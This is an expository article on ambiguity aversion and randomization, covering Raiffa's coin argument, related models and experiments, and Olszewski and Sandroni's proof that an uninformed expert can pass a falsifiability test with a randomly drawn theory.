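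Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't settle the matter, because the expert has to answer before the ball is drawn and their uncertainty aversion axiom is about a coin tossed afterwards. In the version of Anscombe and Aumann's framework that they used, the state comes first and the lottery second. Extending the axiom to an earlier toss requires a further assumption, which Anscombe and Aumann made and called reversal of order, that the agent doesn't care whether the coin or the state comes first. Some theorists assume the opposite. For example, Lu (2021) bases the model in *Random ambiguity* on the view that a coin tossed before the state is realised does not help, since the ambiguity is about the state.

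Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, give another argument against the coin that also applies to the contract. One can describe the expert's plan as a coin that chooses between two ambiguous answers, or equally as an urn that chooses between two bets on the coin. If the ball is red, the expert wins on tails, and if it is black, the expert wins on heads. Each bet has known odds, so letting an urn of unknown composition choose between them adds ambiguity where there was none, and an ambiguity-averse person could well dislike that. Monet and Vergopoulos develop a model in which the coin comes first and provides no protection, though they consider both orders equally plausible and say that many decision problems specify neither.

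### Saito's weight

Saito's own model allows for agents anywhere between the two positions. It values a randomised choice at

δ × (value before the toss) + (1 − δ) × (value after the toss),

where the number δ describes the agent. For the contract this is 0.5δ − (1 − δ), or 1.5δ − 1. The toss is therefore worth taking only if δ is above 2/3. An agent who gives the two values equal weight gets −0.25 and refuses.

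The threshold depends on the contract. It falls to 0.4 if the penalty is 2.5 instead of 3, and it is about 0.34 with a penalty of 3 and a hundred colours. For any δ below 1, however, there is a penalty that deters the expert regardless of the number of colours.

To derive the formula, Saito kept the axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler, applied certainty independence to early and late lotteries separately, and replaced reversal of order with a weaker condition. In his example, an agent can toss a coin to decide between a bet on red and a bet on black, or to decide between a sure win and a sure loss. For each colour of ball, both plans give an even chance of winning, so under reversal of order they must be equally good. But the first toss always leaves the agent with an ambiguous bet, while the outcomes of the second involve no ambiguity. Saito's weaker condition requires indifference only when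 two plans match both for each state and for each possible result of the toss.

The axioms allow δ to lie outside the range from 0 to 1. An agent with δ = 1 agrees with Raiffa, one with δ = 0 gains nothing from the coin toss, and one with a negative δ would pay to avoid it. People with a negative δ may exist. Saito reports an experiment by Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler in which 17 of the 35 ambiguity-averse subjects were indifferent to a coin toss between ambiguous bets. Some of the other 18 liked the toss and some disliked it. Of the 14 ambiguity-neutral subjects, 12 were also neutral towards the toss.

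Saito's δ is a matter of taste, and nothing in the model implies that a particular expert should have a high or a low one. An expert deciding whether to sign would presumably want to know whether tossing the coin actually protects against ambiguity.

### When nature makes its choice

Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, tie the answer to how the unknown probability law comes about. Their agent believes that nature acts twice. Before the agent moves, nature selects a scenario, which is a set of priors. After the agent has moved, nature picks one prior from that set. The agent knows neither choice and expects the worst of both. A coin helps against the first choice, which nature has already made and can't adapt to the result of the toss. It is no help against the second. The value of a fair toss between *f* and *g* is

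min over scenarios *M* of [½ min *E*(*f*, *P*) + ½ min *E*(*g*, *P*)], where the inner minima run over the priors *P* in *M*.

Suppose the tester's urn will hold 100 balls. Someone has already put in 50 of unknown colours, *x* of them red, and will add the other 50 after the expert's toss. If the coin lands heads and the expert names red, the worst case is that all the new balls are red, which gives red a probability of (*x* + 50)/100. If it lands tails and the expert names black, the worst case is that they are all black, which gives black a probability of (100 − *x*)/100. The average is 0.75 whatever *x* is, so the toss is worth 2 − 3 × 0.75 = −0.25.

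| Balls in the urn before the toss | Value of the toss |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.5 |
| 50 | −0.25 |
| None | −1 |

In general, if a share *k* of the balls is in the urn before the toss, the toss is worth 1.5*k* − 1, which is positive only if *k* is more than two-thirds. This is Saito's formula with *k* in place of δ. The expert can now look for evidence about *k* by asking who filled the urn and when.

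If the urn was filled before the coin toss, Raiffa's argument seems stronger than the opposing one. To get −1, the expert must fear that the urn's contents depend on a coin tossed after the urn was closed. Wald's game has the same structure, since neither Nature nor the statistician sees the other's choice, and Olszewski and Sandroni's expert also uses the value before the toss. The case for tossing a coin is weaker when someone who can still influence the data might learn what the expert said, as when a central bank reads a forecast before setting interest rates.

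### Sticking to the result

Even with a closed urn, an expert who values the toss at 0.5 beforehand still has to act on the result afterwards, when the worst-case rule gives a different answer.

Suppose the expert tosses the coin before signing. If it lands heads, signing now means naming red, which is worth −1. Refusing is worth 0, so the expert refuses. The same happens after tails. An expert who foresees this knows that the plan will never be carried out and has no reason to toss the coin.

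If the expert signs first, they can no longer walk away. Naming red or black is worth −1, but another toss is worth 0.5, so the expert tosses again, and then has the same reason to toss once more. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2024) describes this regress for a person choosing between an ambiguous urn and a bet with known odds, who may toss the coin repeatedly and end up taking the known odds. The regress does less harm under the tester's contract because the expert has no safe option and, if there is a deadline, will answer with the result of the last toss, which is as random as the first. Signing therefore largely commits the expert to the plan.

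Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, treat this kind of inconsistency as a reason to doubt that people should like such coins. An agent may prefer *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, yet prefer a toss between *g* and *h* to *f*. Whichever way the coin lands, she then holds an act she considers worse than *f*. The expert who tosses before signing is an example, with refusal as *f* and the two colours as *g* and *h*.

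In their own model, the agent never gains from an early toss and may lose by it. She can narrow her set of priors by thinking harder, though the effort reduces her payoff, and she chooses the set that gives the best result for the prospect she faces. A bet on the temperature in Athens requires her to think only about Athens. If a coin is to choose between that bet and one on the temperature in Beijing, she has to think about both cities, and the bet she ends up with will still be ambiguous.

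One of their examples shows how large the loss can be. There are two states, and the agent can adopt any range of probabilities of width 1/2 without penalty. When she considers naming red in the contract, she supposes that red has a probability between 0 and 1/2, and values the answer at 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. When she considers naming black, she supposes that red has a probability between 1/2 and 1, and again gets 0.5. For a coin toss she needs one range that serves for both answers, and every such range gives −0.25. She would therefore sign the contract and name a colour of her choice, but would refuse to let a coin choose. The example shows that an agent can have a coherent reason to dislike the coin. It is no objection to Raiffa's calculation for the worst-case expert, because this agent is too flexible in her beliefs to be a strict pessimist.

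Others defend the plan by arguing that a rational agent should carry it out. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains that he saw a person making decisions over time as a present self and several future selves, who can reach a cooperative arrangement that benefits them all. The paper calls the psychological feasibility of this a fundamental problem. For example, a pessimist who sees that the coin has landed heads has to name red while believing that the urn may contain nothing else.

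The expert also can't expect the toss to change the beliefs that cause the problem. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) describes a condition proposed by Sophie Bade, under which agents don't update their beliefs in response to signals unrelated to the environment, such as a coin flip. An expert who has seen heads therefore has the same set of priors as before, and the same fear of an all-red urn. The paper also studies a principal who profits from offering an ambiguity-averse agent a contract with ambiguous terms. It proves that the principal loses this advantage entirely if the agent can randomise between choices (use a mixed strategy).

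The expert can remove the temptation to toss again by writing "red" on one card and "black" on another, sealing them in identical envelopes, shuffling them and handing one to the tester. The expert then learns which colour was chosen only when it is too late to change it. This would not reassure someone who thinks that nature can respond to the colour inside the sealed envelope.

### Do people hedge with a coin?

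This dispute matters to experimenters because many of them ask subjects several questions and pay for one chosen at random. That payment rule can serve as Raiffa's coin. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, tested whether it does. They showed subjects a known bag, which held one red and one blue chip, and an unknown bag, which held two chips of undisclosed colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown bag, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a slightly smaller prize to avoid ambiguity.

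In the control group, subjects picked a colour and then chose a bag to bet on. In the other groups, they chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and a die determined which choice counted. A subject who chooses the unknown bag both times has an even chance of winning €10.20, whichever colour is drawn. That is better than the known bag's even chance of €10, so an ambiguity-averse person who treats the two questions as one decision should choose the unknown bag both times.

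Aoyama and Hanaki (2024) repeated the experiment at four Japanese universities and reported the results in a September 2025 revision of *Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity*. The table shows how many subjects always chose the known bag.

| Group | Baillon and colleagues | Aoyama and Hanaki |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 42 of 84 (50%) | 39 of 110 (35.5%) |
| Two questions, die rolled before the choices | 25 of 87 (28.7%) | 51 of 112 (45.5%) |
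| Two questions, die rolled after the draw | 22 of 87 (25.3%) | 45 of 111 (40.5%) |

Baillon and colleagues concluded that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects had treated the two questions as a single decision and used the die as a hedge, while the other half had considered each question separately. The order of die and draw made little difference, which is a problem for theories in which hedging depends on that order. Their earlier theoretical paper, *Experimental Elicitation of Ambiguity Attitude Using the Random Incentive System*, had suggested that rolling the die first might prevent hedging, provided that subjects also think about the steps in that order, which the subjects in the experiment apparently did not.

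A follow-up study varied when the experimenters filled the unknown bag. On Ke and Zhang's account, a die rolled before the bag is filled should offer no protection. Even with this timing, substantially fewer subjects showed ambiguity aversion when a die chose between two questions than when there was only one. If subjects had been mentally tossing coins, as Raiffa recommended, filling the bag after the decision should have made them more cautious in the one-question version, but it made no detectable difference.

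Aoyama and Hanaki found no significant effect of the die, although they had chosen a sample size that gave them a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. A second experiment, with their own design, gave the same result, with 44.2% of subjects avoiding ambiguity when asked one question and 49.1% when asked two. Aoyama and Hanaki suspect that their subjects were more inclined than the original subjects to consider each question separately. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, since earlier studies disagree widely on how common that habit is. The finding that half of ambiguity-averse people integrate their choices has so far held for one group of subjects and may not hold elsewhere.

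In these experiments, subjects had to discover the hedge for themselves. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, built one into the design. Their subjects could bet on white from an urn with 49 white and 51 red balls, or on green or yellow from an urn with 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Before the bet, the experimenters would draw two balls with replacement from the second urn. Subjects had to say in advance how they would bet after each of the four possible results.

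Green then yellow is as likely as yellow then green, whatever the urn contains, so the two results act as a fair coin. A subject who bets on green after one and on yellow after the other wins half the time when the balls differ, while betting on white in both cases wins only 49% of the time. No maxmin agent should therefore choose white after both mixed results, but 17 of the 27 subjects did. One more subject chose a different plan that was also worse than an available alternative, bringing the total to 18, or two-thirds. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 83%. When asked what they would have done without the two preliminary draws, 15 of the 17 answered white. They seem to have been following the usual Ellsberg pattern without noticing the hedge.

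In their 2024 study, Kuzmics and colleagues therefore told people about it. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, 364 students each placed one bet with a $10 prize, using the same two urns but without preliminary draws. Some could also choose a coin option, in which a fellow student would toss a real coin after the draw and the experimenters would set the bet to green or yellow accordingly. The coin option gives a 50% chance of winning, compared with 49% for betting on white.

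Before betting, some students watched short videos. One video went through the possible colours of the ball and explained that choosing by coin flip wins half the time in each case, which is Raiffa's calculation. The other went through the two sides of the coin and explained that nobody can state the chance of winning in either case, as his critics argue. Neither video recommended a bet. Students without the coin option heard about an imaginary coin instead.

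| Videos | White, no coin option | White, coin option available | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 58 (45%) | 20 of 54 (37%) | 14 of 54 (26%) |
| Raiffa's calculation | 12 of 44 (27%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| The critics' point | not tested | 18 of 44 (41%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |
| Both | 35 of 60 (58%) | 13 of 56 (23%) | 31 of 56 (55%) |

Hearing Raiffa's calculation made the coin far more popular, and it remained the most common choice among students who heard both sides. Since the videos added no information about the payoffs, many students can't have fully understood the bets from the instructions alone.

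The imaginary coin was less successful. After hearing only Raiffa's calculation, fewer students bet on white, but 24 of the other 32 chose green and only 8 chose yellow. A fair coin would rarely produce such a split, so many of them probably just picked a colour. After both videos, 58% of the students without a coin option bet on white, compared with 23% of those who had one. Kuzmics and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data, but the gap is large and consistent with the commitment problem. They suggest that some people would like to randomise but can't do it to their own satisfaction, so they want someone else to toss the coin and hold them to the result.

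A fifth or more of the students bet on white whatever they had heard. Doubts about timing can't explain this, because the students knew that the coin would be tossed after the draw, and with that order the coin is the better choice in Saito's model and in Ke and Zhang's too.

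## How an uninformed pessimist values a falsifiable theory

An expert who judges a coin toss before the coin lands, as Raiffa advised, has good reason to sign the one-draw contract. The tester can't solve this problem by collecting more evidence than a single ball. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that even if she collects data forever and sets the fine at a million times the reward, an expert who knows nothing and judges by the worst path can expect to gain by giving her a falsifiable theory.

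The tester's insistence on a falsifiable theory comes from Popper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was struck by the contrast between Einstein's relativity, which would have failed if massive bodies did not deflect light, and psychoanalysis, which could accommodate any human behaviour. He saw this as a weakness of psychoanalysis and concluded that a scientific theory has to prohibit something. Falsifiability is now an important part of the Daubert standard, which American judges use to exclude "junk science" from expert testimony. Olszewski and Sandroni wanted to know whether the criterion still works when the person who supplies the theory may be bluffing.

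### One draw from an urn with *n* colours

With *n* colours in the urn, naming one colour for certain is worth *u* − *d* to an ignorant expert, while naming one at random with equal probability is worth *u* − *d*/*n*. No other plan guarantees more. The probabilities of naming each colour add up to 1, so at least one is 1/*n* or higher, and if the urn contains only balls of that colour, the expert's expected payoff is at most *u* − *d*/*n*.

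An expert who has looked inside the urn can name the rarest colour. The shares of the *n* colours also add up to 1, so the rarest has a share of at most 1/*n*, and the informed expert expects at least *u* − *d*/*n*. If all the colours are equally common, the expected payoff is exactly *u* − *d*/*n*. Every informed expert therefore accepts, whatever the urn contains, exactly when

*u* ≥ *d*/*n*.

The ignorant expert accepts under the same condition. At equality both are indifferent, which counts as accepting. The table shows the payoffs for ten colours and a reward of 1.

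| Expert | Penalty of 8 | Penalty of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant, names one colour for certain | −7 | −11 |
| Ignorant, chooses at random | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Informed, all ten colours equally common | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Informed, one colour missing from the urn | 1 | 1 |

A penalty of 12 deters the ignorant expert, but it also deters any informed expert who has seen an urn in which every colour makes up more than a twelfth of the balls. The tester may be content with that, but if she wants to hear from every informed expert, whatever they have seen, she has to accept the ignorant one too.

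Making the expert rule out more colours doesn't help. Suppose the expert must name *j* colours and pays the fine if any of them comes out. The *j* rarest colours together make up at most *j*/*n* of the urn, so every informed expert accepts if *u* ≥ *jd*/*n*. An ignorant expert can pick *j* colours uniformly at random. Whichever colour comes out, the chance that it is among them is *j*/*n*, so this expert accepts under the same condition.

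The contract also gives an informed expert a reason to misreport. If the urn contains every colour, the expert has to declare one of them impossible to get the reward. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that this is the only distortion, since the expert has no reason to misstate the relative odds of the other colours.

### Falsifiable theories about an endless future

When data keep arriving, the expert submits a theory instead of a colour. Olszewski and Sandroni call a theory falsifiable if every finite record has some finite continuation to which the theory gives probability zero. Three theories about an endless series of red and black balls illustrate the definition:

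- "Every ball will be red" is falsifiable, because a black ball would contradict it at any time.
- "Red and black each have a probability of 1/2 in every draw" is not falsifiable, because it gives every finite record a positive probability.
- "The first ball will be red, and after that each colour has a probability of 1/2" is not falsifiable either. A black ball on the first draw would contradict it, but after a red one it no longer rules anything out.

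The definition thus requires a theory to remain open to refutation forever. Only a record to which the theory assigns a probability of exactly zero counts as a refutation. Popper knew that this standard was awkward for statements about probability, which he described as "impervious to strict falsification". One remedy, dating to the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, is to treat very unlikely events as impossible. Olszewski and Sandroni used the strict standard for this contract.

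The contract otherwise works as it did for one draw. The tester pays the expert *u* for a falsifiable theory and then compares it with the data in every period. If the data so far ever have probability zero under the theory, the expert loses *d*, for a total payoff of *u* − *d* no matter when this happens. Otherwise, the total payoff is *u*.

An expert who draws a theory at random therefore has a worst-case value of

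*u* − *d* × (highest chance of refutation on any path).

Any falsifiable theory fails on some paths, so submitting one without randomising is worth *u* − *d* to the pessimist. To make signing worthwhile, the expert needs a random plan that keeps the chance of refutation below *u*/*d* on every path.

### Forbidden strings

The expert should rule out as few outcomes as possible, and should choose outcomes that are unlikely to occur. With two colours, there are 2,097,152 possible strings of 21 balls. Suppose the expert tosses a coin 21 times, writes down the resulting string of reds and blacks, and announces that the next 21 balls will not match it exactly. Whatever the 21 balls are, the chance that the expert wrote down the same string is one in 2,097,152.

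This is equivalent to the one-draw contract, with strings in place of colours. Drawing a block of 21 balls is like drawing once from an urn with 2,097,152 colours. In the one-draw contract, the tester sets the number of colours, and a high enough penalty deters the expert. But when data keep arriving, the expert can make the number of possible strings as large as they like by choosing a longer block.

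The theory must still rule something out after the first 21 balls, so the expert divides the whole future into blocks and forbids one string in each. The blocks can't all have the same length, because over an endless series of equal blocks the data are certain to match a forbidden string eventually. If the reward is 1 and the fine is 1,000,000, the total chance of refutation has to stay below one in a million. Two blocks of 21 balls bring the total to about 0.95 in a million, and a third raises it to about 1.43 in a million.

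The solution is to make each block one ball longer than the last. Each extra ball halves the chance of a match, so the chances are 2⁻²¹, 2⁻²², 2⁻²³ and so on. Their infinite sum is only 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

The expert also has to provide forecasts, because a theory must give probabilities for every period. The simplest choice is to treat all the strings in a block as equally likely, except for the forbidden one, which gets probability zero. Take a block of three balls in which the forbidden string is red, black, red. The other seven strings have a probability of 1/7 each, and the forecasts follow from counting them:

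| Balls so far in the block | Probability that the next ball is red |
|---|---|
| None | 3/7 |
| Red | 2/3 |
| Red, black | 0 |
| Anything else | 1/2 |

In a block of 21 balls, the first forecast gives the colour that begins the forbidden string a probability of about 0.4999998. The forecasts differ noticeably from 1/2 only if the data have followed the forbidden string almost to its end. For nearly all records, then, the theory is indistinguishable in practice from one that always gives each colour a probability of 1/2, which the tester would have rejected as unfalsifiable.

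### The proof

Proposition 1 in *Falsifiability* states that for any positive *u* and *d*, the expert has a random plan with a worst-case value above zero. The proof works for any finite number *n* ≥ 2 of possible outcomes. Let *N*ₖ be the number of different strings that could fill block *k*. A block of *M* periods has *n*ᴹ possible strings.

1. **Choose the lengths.** The expert picks a number ε between 0 and *u*/*d*, and makes the blocks long enough for 1/*N*₁ + 1/*N*₂ + 1/*N*₃ + … to be less than ε. Adding one period to each successive block is enough, provided that the first block is long enough.
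2. **Draw the strings.** For each block, the expert draws one forbidden string, giving every possible string the same chance and drawing separately for each block.
3. **Build the theory.** The theory treats the blocks as independent. Within each block, it gives the forbidden string probability zero and every other string the same positive probability.
4. **Check that the theory is falsifiable.** Take any finite record. Let the current block run to its end, and let the next block match its forbidden string exactly. The theory gives this continuation probability zero.
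5. **Check that nothing else can refute it.** Suppose that no complete block in a record matches its forbidden string. Each complete block then contains a string with positive probability. If the last block is incomplete, it can still end in at least two ways, and the theory forbids at most one of them. The whole record therefore has positive probability.
6. **Bound the chance of refutation.** Take any path and cut it into blocks. By steps 4 and 5, the data refute the theory exactly when the path contains the forbidden string in at least one block. For the first block the chance is 1/*N*₁, whatever string the path contains there, because the expert drew the forbidden string with equal chances. For the second block it is 1/*N*₂, and so on. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the total is less than ε.
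7. **Calculate the value.** On every path, the expected payoff is at least *u* − ε*d*, and this is positive because ε is less than *u*/*d*.

Olszewski and Sandroni define the theory slightly differently. They start from a process in which all outcomes are equally likely in every period, then condition on the event that no block matches its forbidden string. This produces the same theory because the blocks of the original process are independent.

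The plan has no especially bad path. On every path the exact chance of refutation is

1 − (1 − 1/*N*₁)(1 − 1/*N*₂)(1 − 1/*N*₃)…,

which doesn't depend on the data. If Nature were a hostile player who knew the expert's method but not the result of the draws, that knowledge would be useless. Errors in the tester's records don't help her either. A mistake replaces one path with another, and the bound holds for both, as long as the mistakes don't depend on the forbidden strings.

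### A reward of 1 and a fine of 1,000,000

With two outcomes, a reward of 1 and a fine of 1,000,000, the expert must keep the chance of refutation below one in a million. The table shows how the result depends on the length of the first block when each later block is one period longer than the last.

| Length of first block | Chance of refutation is at most | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 periods | 2⁻¹⁹, or 1.91 in a million | about −0.907 |
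| 21 periods | 2⁻²⁰, or 0.954 in a million | about 0.046 |
| 25 periods | 2⁻²⁴, or 0.060 in a million | about 0.940 |
| 31 periods | 2⁻³⁰, or 0.001 in a million | about 0.999 |

The second row shows the plan with blocks of 21, 22, 23 and more periods. Its value is at least 1 − 1,000,000/1,048,576, or about 0.046. With longer blocks, the expert can bring the value as close to the full reward as they like.

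The expert's payoff is almost always 1, even though the contract's value is only 0.046. If 1,048,576 ignorant experts each signed such a contract and drew their own strings, the tester could expect to fine about one of them. She would pay 1,048,576 in rewards and collect about 1,000,000 from that fine, so the experts would gain 0.046 each on average.

Collecting more data hardly improves her chances. Half the total risk of refutation falls in the first block, which ends after 21 periods, three-quarters falls by period 43, and seven-eighths by period 66, a little over two months with daily data. If the theory has survived until then, the chance that the data will ever refute it is about one in 8.4 million.

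### What the result means for Popper's criterion

In the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2011, Olszewski and Sandroni concluded that falsifiability "has no power to distinguish scientific theories from worthless theories" when experts are strategic, meaning that they choose their theories with the contract in mind.

Falsifiability is still considered a fundamental distinction between theories that have already been put forward. Data can conclusively refute "every ball will be red" but never "each colour has a probability of 1/2". An honest expert who wants to find out whether a theory is wrong should therefore offer one that data can refute. Many sequences of outcomes would refute even the theory that an ignorant expert picks at random. But if a falsifiable theory survives, the tester can't conclude that its author knew anything, because she doesn't see how the expert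 arrived at it and an ignorant expert can produce theories that almost always survive.

The requirement excludes so little because every process has a falsifiable near-copy. Suppose an informed expert knows the true process, and it gives every finite record a positive probability, so that reporting it honestly would violate the requirement. For each block *k*, the expert can find the string that the process makes least likely, which has probability at most 1/*N*ₖ. The expert then submits the true process conditioned on avoiding all these strings. This theory is falsifiable, and the probability it gives any event is within ε of the true one. Its chance of refutation is also at most ε, so the expert expects to gain by signing and gives the tester a nearly exact description of the true process.

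The tester therefore can't identify an ignorant expert by the odd little exclusions in a theory, because an informed expert may well have to include them too. The informed expert's other forecasts are nearly correct and the ignorant expert's are worthless, but the falsifiability requirement doesn't help the tester tell them apart.

A follower of Popper could reply that he asked for much more than the possibility of refutation. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) has a whole chapter on degrees of testability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that theories are valuable in science when they have a high informative content, which makes them improbable and easy to test severely. By this standard the ignorant expert's theory is terrible, because it forbids only one string in two million, then one in four million, and so on, while "All swans are white"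 forbids every path except one.

This is a fair defence of Popper's wider view of science, but the tester can't easily turn it into a better contract. Suppose she demands a theory that rules out one of the two colours in every period, so that the expert has to predict every ball. An ignorant expert who predicts by coin toss has only a 2⁻²⁰ chance of surviving 20 draws, so a large fine will deter them. But if red and black each have a probability of 1/2 in every draw, an expert who knows this has the same chance of surviving and will refuse too. Demanding bold predictions works well when the process is predictable, but the tester doesn't know whether it is.

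*Tractable Falsifiability* (2015) proposes strengthening the criterion in a different way, by requiring a short proof whenever an observation is inconsistent with a theory. The ignorant expert could probably meet that requirement too, because the tester can prove that the data contradict the theory just by pointing to the block that matches the theory's forbidden string.

In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher John Norton argues that good science differs from bad in how strongly the evidence supports it, and that falsifiability was always the wrong test. His objection would apply even if every expert were honest. It also suggests that the contract is missing a step, because the expert submits a theory before any data arrive and the tester never asks what evidence supports it. If she did, an honest but ignorant expert would have to admit that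 the theory was based on coin tosses, but a dishonest one could invent evidence, which she would then need a way to check.

Earlier work had shown that ignorant experts could pass tests other than falsifiability. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, surveys the literature on what he calls "strategic hypothesis testing". Its first results showed, surprisingly, that if a forecaster who knows the true process will pass a test, someone who knows the test but nothing about the data can often pass it too. According to Olszewski and Sandroni, the classes of tests in the earlier papers excluded falsification, which they considered the main test of interest.

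### Assumptions that are extreme on purpose

Olszewski and Sandroni deliberately made several assumptions extreme, including the expert's pessimism, so that the result would still hold under milder conditions.

| Assumption | What happens if it is relaxed |
|---|---|
| Data never end, and the tester never stops checking | Only some of the blocks matter, so the chance of refutation falls |
| A fine in the distant future hurts as much as one today | A late fine matters less, while the reward still comes at the start |
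| The fine can be as large as the tester likes | A limit on the fine can only reduce the expert's loss |
| The expert knows nothing about the process | An expert who can rule out some processes has fewer worst cases to fear |
| The expert looks only at the worst path | Any average over paths is at least as high as the worst case |

Each of these changes leaves the expert at least as willing to sign, so the result is more robust than it might seem from the strange case of an ignorant pessimist who risks a fine of a million for a reward of 1.

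Other assumptions favour the expert, and relaxing them could reverse the result. The expert has to value the random plan before drawing the strings, and whatever produces the data must not be able to react to the strings drawn. The tester must also be willing to accept a strange theory. Olszewski and Sandroni follow Popper in treating prediction as the main purpose of a theory, and their tester assigns no probabilities of her own to theories. A real tester would probably question a theory that gave nearly even odds for every future ball, with an endless list of arbitrary exceptions.

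With unlimited data, the expert also needs an infinite number of coin tosses before the first observation, one for each future period. If the expert could submit only theories that fit into a finite text, all such theories could be arranged in a numbered list. Because each theory is falsifiable, some record refutes the first, a continuation of that record refutes the second, a further continuation refutes the third, and so on. The result is a single path that refutes every theory on the list, so the worst-case value is *u* − *d* however the expert randomises among them.

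This matters little in practice if the tester has a deadline. If she will stop after 1,000 periods, the expert needs at most 1,000 coin tosses and can fill in the later strings arbitrarily, because nobody will check them. But if she may go on for any length of time, only an infinitely long theory can overcome the added difficulty, so a pessimist who has to write the theory down in full should refuse.

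The informed expert in the model also has nothing left to learn. That assumption matters too. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that falsifiability can identify worthless theories if the informed expert can acquire additional information.

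## Very large penalties and very small rewards

In Olszewski and Sandroni's model, the tester can make the fine as large and the reward as small as she likes, and the ignorant expert still signs the contract. The order of events matters because the expert designs a random plan to suit the amounts the tester has already announced. An expert who faces an infinite fine, or who learns its size only after submitting the theory, is in a much worse position.

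### A plan for each fine

Let *q* be a plan's highest chance of refutation on any path, so that its worst-case value is *u* − *qd*. For any fine the tester announces, the expert can find a plan with *q* below *u*/*d*. But a large enough fine makes the same plan's worst-case value negative. The table shows the worst-case values of two plans for a reward of 1 and two possible outcomes per period. In both plans, each block is one period longer than the last.

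| Fine | First block of 21 periods | First block of 31 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.046 | 0.999 |
| 1 billion | about −953 | 0.069 |
| 1 trillion | about −954,000 | about −930 |

Longer blocks allow the expert to accept a larger fine, but for any block length, a large enough fine makes the plan a losing one. Only a plan with *q* equal to zero could withstand every fine.

### Why every plan carries some risk

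No such plan exists. The proof uses only the definition of a falsifiable theory and the fact that finite records are countable, which means that they all fit in a single numbered list. With *n* possible outcomes, the list starts with the *n* records of length 1, continues with the *n*² records of length 2, and so on.

1. Take any random plan for choosing a falsifiable theory. For each finite record *h*, let *q*(*h*) be the chance that the plan selects a theory that gives *h* probability zero.
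2. Every falsifiable theory gives at least one finite record probability zero. Whichever theory the plan selects, it therefore forbids at least one record on the list.
3. The plan is thus certain to forbid at least one record, so the separate chances *q*(*h*) add up to at least 1, even though the list is infinite.
4. If every *q*(*h*) were zero, their sum would be zero. So *q*(*h*) is above zero for at least one record *h*.
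5. On any path that begins with this record, the data refute the expert's theory with a chance of at least *q*(*h*).

If the fine is infinite, the expected payoff on such a path is minus infinity, however small *q*(*h*) is, so an expert who judges by the worst path has to refuse.

The proof depends on refutation happening in finite time. If a theory could qualify by ruling out only a single infinite path, an expert could toss a coin forever and rule out the sequence that came up. The chance that this sequence matches any given path is zero, because there are uncountably many paths. But the tester could never declare such a theory refuted in finite time.

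An infinite fine also deters many informed experts. If red and black each have a probability of 1/2 in every draw, every finite record has a positive probability, so an expert who knows this can't safely rule out any record. Informed experts can sign only if they know that the true process is falsifiable. They can then report it honestly, and the data will contradict it with probability zero.

### Fines of unknown size

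A tester can get the same effect from a finite fine by keeping its size secret. Suppose she promises that the fine is finite but will reveal the figure only after the expert has submitted a theory. By then the expert's plan is fixed and its *q* is above zero, so a large enough finite fine could push the expected loss above any given amount. A pessimist who can't rule out any figure must refuse, just as if the fine were infinite.

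Keeping the size of the fine secret isn't enough by itself. If the expert knows that the fine can't exceed a billion, a plan designed for a billion also works for every smaller fine. If the tester picks the fine at random with known odds, only its average matters, because the worst-case value is *u* − *q* × (average fine). The average can be infinite even when the fine is almost always modest. Suppose the fine is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. It is below 1,000 more than 99.8% of the time, but each possible fine adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. An expert who judges contracts by expected payoff would refuse this one.

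Most real experts have some idea of the most they can lose, since nobody can take more from them than they have. They can set this limit high, because they lose very little by preparing for a larger fine.

### How block length grows with the fine

If the first block has *M* periods and each later block is one period longer, the chance of refutation is at most

*n*⁻ᴹ × (1 + 1/*n* + 1/*n*² + …) = *n*¹⁻ᴹ/(*n* − 1).

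With two outcomes, this is below *u*/*d* when

*M* > 1 + log₂(*d*/*u*).

| Fine divided by reward | First block needed with two outcomes |
|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 11 periods |
| 1 million | 21 periods |
| 1 billion | 31 periods |
| 1 trillion | 41 periods |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 334 periods |

Doubling the fine adds one period to each block. Even if the fine is 10¹⁰⁰ times the reward, the first block needs less than a year of daily data. Blocks are shorter when there are more outcomes. With ten outcomes and a fine a million times the reward, a first block of 7 periods is enough.

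Olszewski and Sandroni's own proof has a slightly shorter first block and much longer later ones. They pick a small number *r* and make block *t* so long that the chance of a match is below *r*ᵗ. With two outcomes and a ratio of a million, blocks of 20, 40, 60 and more periods are long enough. The first block accounts for nearly all the risk, which still totals about 0.954 in a million.

The expert can't do much better than this. Suppose that every theory the plan may select forbids some record of at most *T* periods. A theory that forbids a short record also forbids all its continuations, so each of these theories forbids at least one record of exactly *T* periods. There are *n*ᵀ records of that length, and by the same counting as before, their chances of being forbidden add up to at least 1, so at least one of them has a chance of 1/*n*ᵀ or more. To keep every record's chance below *u*/*d*,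 the expert needs *T* to be greater than log*ₙ*(*d*/*u*), which is nearly the length of the first block in the plans above.

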